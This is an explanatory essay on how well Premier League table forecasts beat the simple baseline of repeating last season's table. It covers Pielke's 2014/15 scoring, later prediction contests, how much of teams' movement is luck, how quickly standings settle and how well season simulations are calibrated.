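The *persistence forecast* is the prediction that this season's table will repeat last season's. It requires no knowledge of transfers, managers or form, so it is a useful minimum standard for other forecasts. Pielke (2015), in *The Premier League*, used it to test 60 forecasts of the 2014/15 season by betting companies, statistical modellers, journalists and fans.

Pielke scored each forecast by squaring the number of places it was wrong for each team, adding the squares and taking the square root. Last year's table, used as a forecast, scored 12.5. He calls this score the root mean square error, but that measure would divide the sum by 20, the number of teams, before taking the root, which gives a typical error of 2.8 places per team. The two best forecasts, from Bloomberg Sports and the rating site Clubelo, scored 10.6, or 2.4 places per team.

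| Group | Forecasts | Better than last year's table | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting lines | 4 | 2 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Models | 28 | 3 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| Journalists | 18 | 2 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Fans | 10 | 0 | 13.0 | 18.4 |

Only seven of the 60 forecasts were more accurate than using the previous season's table as the forecast. All 60 were still better than a random order, which would score about 36 (lower is better), while the worst forecast scored 21.1.

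Those standings have three gaps because three teams were relegated. Filling the gaps with the promoted clubs in the order they went up, with Leicester 18th, Burnley 19th and Queens Park Rangers 20th, gives exactly Pielke's 12.5. Burnley and Queens Park Rangers finished in those positions, and Leicester came 14th.

The 12.5 was also lucky. On the assumptions above, a forecaster who knew every team's exact strength would average about 14 on Pielke's scale, and would score between about 10 and 18 in two seasons out of three. The previous season's table therefore forecast 2014/15 better than perfect knowledge of team strength would forecast an average season. Forecasters who did slightly worse than the table may have been good but unlucky.

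### Other seasons

A prediction contest hosted on an Oxford University web page allows the same comparison for other years, because the organiser enters last year's table as a competitor. Entrants rank the 20 teams, and their score is the total number of places by which their rankings are wrong. *Entries* gives the scores for 2023/24, and *Premiership Predictions 2024-25* gives those for 2024/25. *Premiership Predictions 2025-26* lists the entries for the latest season, which can be scored against the final table. In the table below, the promoted clubs always fill the last three places in order of promotion.

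| Season | Total places wrong | Places per team | Pielke's scale | Forecasts that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 44 | 2.2 | 12.5 | 7 of 60 |
| 2018/19 | 50 | 2.5 | 16.3 | – |
| 2023/24 | 54 | 2.7 | 14.9 | 29 of 47 |
| 2024/25 | 64 | 3.2 | 20.2 | 16 of 43 |
| 2025/26 | 74 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 4 of 49 |

The previous season's table was a more accurate forecast in 2014/15 than in any of the other four seasons, and the share of forecasters who beat it has ranged from 8% to 62%. The Oxford contest's results in 2014/15 were like Pielke's. *New Improved Predict-o-footy-o-matic* reports that only two entrants scored below 44 and two equalled the previous season's table.

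The most surprising season was 2025/26. The previous season's table gave its worst forecast of the five seasons, with Manchester United 12 places too low and promoted Sunderland 13 places too low, yet only four entries beat it. Much of the reason was Tottenham, who had finished 17th the year before and did so again, while 43 of the 49 lists had them recovering to the top ten. Two lists that an entrant got from ChatGPT made the same mistake and scored 84 and 88.

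Phil McNulty of the BBC made forecasts for four of these seasons. In 2023/24 his forecast had a smaller error than the previous season's table, 38 places against 54. His error was larger in 2024/25 (76 against 64) and 2025/26 (90 against 74), and slightly larger in Pielke's test (12.7 against 12.5). Four seasons are too few to judge how good a forecaster he is, but they show that one good year proves little.

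Averaged over the five seasons, last year's table was wrong by 2.9 places per team. A random order would be wrong by 6.7 places and a perfectly informed forecaster by about 2.5, so copying last year's table achieves about 90% of the possible improvement over a random order. Experts may know much more than last year's table shows, but they struggle to beat it mainly because so little improvement is left.

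### Promoted clubs

Experts should have an advantage in forecasting promoted clubs, because someone has to judge how much their results against weaker opponents are worth. The University of Reading's *Premier League 2018/19 final league table forecast evaluation* (2019) is a warning that this can go badly. The Reading model's August forecast had a correlation of 0.72 with the final positions, compared with 0.80 for the previous season's table.

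Cardiff and Fulham caused most of the difference. The model put them 7th and 9th, and they finished 18th and 19th. The Reading forecasters concluded that they had given too much weight to the two clubs' form in the second division. The model did better with Wolves, the third promoted club. It put them 10th and the persistence forecast put them 18th, and they finished 7th.

Smit, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Dynamic Bayesian forecasting of English Premier League match results*, took a more cautious approach to the same season, giving each promoted club the estimated strength of a club that had just been relegated. Their model predicted the right result in slightly over 60% of matches, but it did worse with the best teams, the worst teams and some of the promoted ones. Placing the promoted clubs in the last three positions is a cruder version of the same reasoning, and 11 of the 15 promoted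 clubs did finish there in the five seasons above.

### Luck or real change?

Clubs that stay in the Premier League usually move about three places from one season to the next. The 17 surviving clubs moved by an average of 2.4 places in 2014/15, 2.2 in 2018/19, 2.9 in 2023/24, 3.8 in 2024/25 and 3.4 in 2025/26. Luck can cause this movement, but so can real changes at a club, such as selling its best striker or appointing a better coach, so the movement alone doesn't prove that league positions are mostly luck.

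Changes in points totals can help to separate luck from real changes in strength. Sports Illustrated's *2025–26 Premier League Table Compared to 2024–25* lists the changes for the 17 clubs that stayed in the league, from Manchester United's gain of 29 points to Liverpool's loss of 24. The typical change, as a root mean square, was 13.8 points. If luck has a variance of 1.43 per match, as Heuer estimated for the Bundesliga, it gives a club's total over 38 matches a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Luck in both seasons would then produce a typical change of 7.4 × √2, or 10.4 points, even if no club had become better or worse. That is 57% of the actual change, measured by variance. The rest would be real change in strength, although 17 clubs are too few for a precise split.

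The same difficulty applies to individual clubs. United appointed Michael Carrick as interim manager mid-season and took 39 points from 17 matches under him, after 32 from the first 21. Luck alone would produce an improvement that large about one time in 40 for a club chosen beforehand. But United were chosen because they had improved the most, so their improvement is weaker evidence for Carrick's effect than that figure suggests.

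In a 2009 study, Heuer and Rubner divided each Bundesliga season since 1965/66 into quarters and compared teams' goal differences between them. A team's goal difference in the first quarter predicted the last quarter as well as it predicted the second, so strength changed little during a season, although Heuer later found a small drift over about four matches. The correlation dropped sharply between the last quarter of one season and the first of the next. Clubs change mainly in the summer, when they buy and sell players.

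Heuer and Rubner found a correlation of about 0.56 between two halves of the same season, and luck keeps it so far below 1. The correlation was about 0.45 between half-seasons a year apart and about 0.29 between those five years apart. Dividing the last two figures by 0.56 removes most of the effect of luck, and leaves a correlation of about 0.8 between a team's true strengths in successive seasons and 0.5 after five years. These figures include only clubs that were in the league in both seasons. So teams do change, but a club's strength this year is still a very good guide to its strength next year. About two fifths of the correlation fades within a couple of years, and the rest takes around a quarter of a century. Heuer and Rubner suggest that the slow part reflects basic properties of a club, such as its finances.

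### How quickly a table settles

During the season, the current table becomes a forecast of the final one. Beggs and colleagues measured how fast this happens in the top four English divisions with *Kendall's tau distance*, the share of all pairs of teams (190 in the Premier League) that are in a different order in two tables. They also simulated leagues of pure luck, in which both teams' goals in every match came from the same Poisson distribution.

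By their fitted curves, about 13 pairs of Premier League teams swap places around the 10th round and six around the 30th, compared with 18 and 11 in the random leagues. The real standings settle sooner because the good teams pull away from the bad ones. The next table compares the standings at three stages with the final ones.

| After round | Correlation with final Premier League table | Same, in random leagues | Leader wins the title | Bottom team finishes bottom |
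|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 41% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 55% | 59% |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 73% | 73% |

Beggs and colleagues write that the standings after 10, 20 and 30 rounds explained 76.9%, 87.0% and 93.9% of the variance in the final standings. These figures are almost the same as the correlations in the table, so they are probably correlations too. If so, the shares of the variance explained are their squares, about 59%, 76% and 88%.

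In the random leagues, nobody can predict the result of any match, but the table after 30 rounds still has a correlation of 0.85 with the final one because the points a team has already won count toward its final total. So a table that hardly moves in April doesn't mean that April's matches are easy to forecast.

After 10 rounds, the final positions of mid-table teams are still hard to forecast. Over the 22 seasons, the Premier League team in 8th place at that point finished anywhere from 4th to 17th, but never 8th.

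The table after three rounds is of little use for forecasting the final one. The Oxford contest also includes this early table as an entry. In 2024/25 it scored 54 places, ten better than last year's table, and only two human entrants beat it. In 2025/26 it would have scored 112, far worse than last year's table, partly because it had Aston Villa 19th and Tottenham 4th.

Jurman's *Seasonal Linear Predictivity in National Football Championships* tested forecasts that extend a team's points so far in a straight line, using 9,386 team seasons from 22 divisions in 11 countries. With ten rounds left, the line missed a team's final total by an average of 4.4 points, and a more flexible statistical method missed it by 3.9. Jurman also simulated 10,000 seasons in which a team received 0, 1 or 3 points at random from each match. The straight line missed these totals by 4.35 points, so its errors for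 real teams are about what luck would produce. Even a forecaster who knew a team's strength exactly would miss its points total over ten matches by about three on average.

In a 20-team league, the line's forecasts of final position were off by an average of 1.87 places per team. Using the table with ten rounds to go as the forecast gave an average error of 1.96 places.

Midseason is the fairest point at which to test how well results so far predict later ones, because half the matches are still to come. The next table gives the typical error in forecasting a team's goal difference over the last 17 matches of a Bundesliga season. The first column of errors comes from Heuer and Rubner, and the second from Heuer's later study.

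| What the forecaster knows at mid-season | 1987/88 to 2007/08 | 2005/06 to 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5 goals | 12.0 goals |
| Goals in the first half of the season | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Chances for goals | – | 8.1 |
| Packing rate | – | 7.6 |
| The team's exact strength | 7 | 6.8 |

The *packing rate* counts how many opponents a team's passes and dribbles leave behind. Forecasts based on it came closest to the limit, but Heuer had only two seasons of data for it. In the earlier period, knowing everything rather than nothing reduced the forecast error by 3.5 goals, and first-half results alone achieved half of that reduction. Forecasting points from those won in the first half of the season gave an error of about six, against a minimum of 4.9. The same limit, expressed as a correlation, is the 0.73 given earlier for mid-season forecasts.

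### What Pielke's test leaves out

Pielke acknowledges that forecasts can be judged in many ways, and says people should agree on the method before they see the results. He measures errors in league places, which has some odd effects. A forecast that is one point wrong about a mid-table team can be two or three places out, while one that is 15 points wrong about the bottom team may still put it in the right place.

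All places also count the same, though most of the money depends on the top and the bottom. *Estimation of final standings in football competitions with a premature ending*, a study of leagues that stopped early because of COVID-19, therefore also counts how many of the top three and bottom three a forecast gets right, in any order. The previous season's table, used as a forecast, got all six right in 2024/25, although it was 64 places wrong overall. In 2014/15, its best season on Pielke's scale, it got four.

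A ranked list also can't show uncertainty or allow for regression toward the mean. A forecaster could take last year's table and move every team a quarter of the way toward the middle, so that 1st becomes 3.4 and 20th becomes 17.6. On Pielke's scale, this would have beaten the unadjusted table in four of the five seasons, for example by 18.6 to 20.2 in 2024/25, and lost by 0.1 in 2014/15. The choice of a quarter benefits from hindsight, but the adjustment requires no knowledge of football. Neither Pielke's ranked lists nor the Oxford contest allows for it, because it doesn't change the teams' order.

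Season simulations avoid this problem by giving each team a probability for every place. Elvidge, in *How to Calculate League Position Probabilities*, explains how his work:

1. Estimate each team's strength from past results, along with how uncertain the estimate is.
2. Pick a plausible strength for every team from within that uncertainty.
3. Play each remaining fixture once, choosing a home win, draw or away win at random according to its probabilities.
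4. Add up the points and record the table.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times and count how often each team finishes in each place.

Forecasters can easily leave out the uncertainty in their estimates of team strength, which makes their forecasts overconfident. Suppose that luck gives a team's total a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and that the estimate of its strength is typically wrong by 0.2 points per match. This error is the same in every match, so it adds up to 7.6 points over 38 matches instead of cancelling out. The combined standard deviation is √(7.4² + 7.6²) = 10.6 points. A simulation that ignores the error would give an 80% range of 9.5 points either side of its forecast, but that range would contain the actual total only about 63% of the time.

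Elvidge found an error of almost exactly this size in his own earlier model. He tested it on 152 forecasts for the top four English divisions from 2016/17 to 2025/26, made at the start of each season and about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through. At the start of the season, the 80% ranges contained 59.75% of the final points totals. After he added winning margins and uncertainty about team strengths to the model, they contained 81.08%. The probabilities for finishing positions improved by about 5%. He notes that the widest ranges at the start of a season are still slightly too narrow. He also notes that future seasons will be a cleaner test, because he had already used these seasons to review the model.

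This sort of overconfidence is visible in probabilities but not in a ranked list. In August 2018 the Reading model gave Cardiff a 0.2% chance of relegation and Fulham 0.4%, and both went down. If those probabilities had been right and the two events independent, that would happen about once in 125,000 seasons. The same forecast gave Manchester City a 92% chance of the title and Liverpool 2%. City won by one point, 98 to 97.
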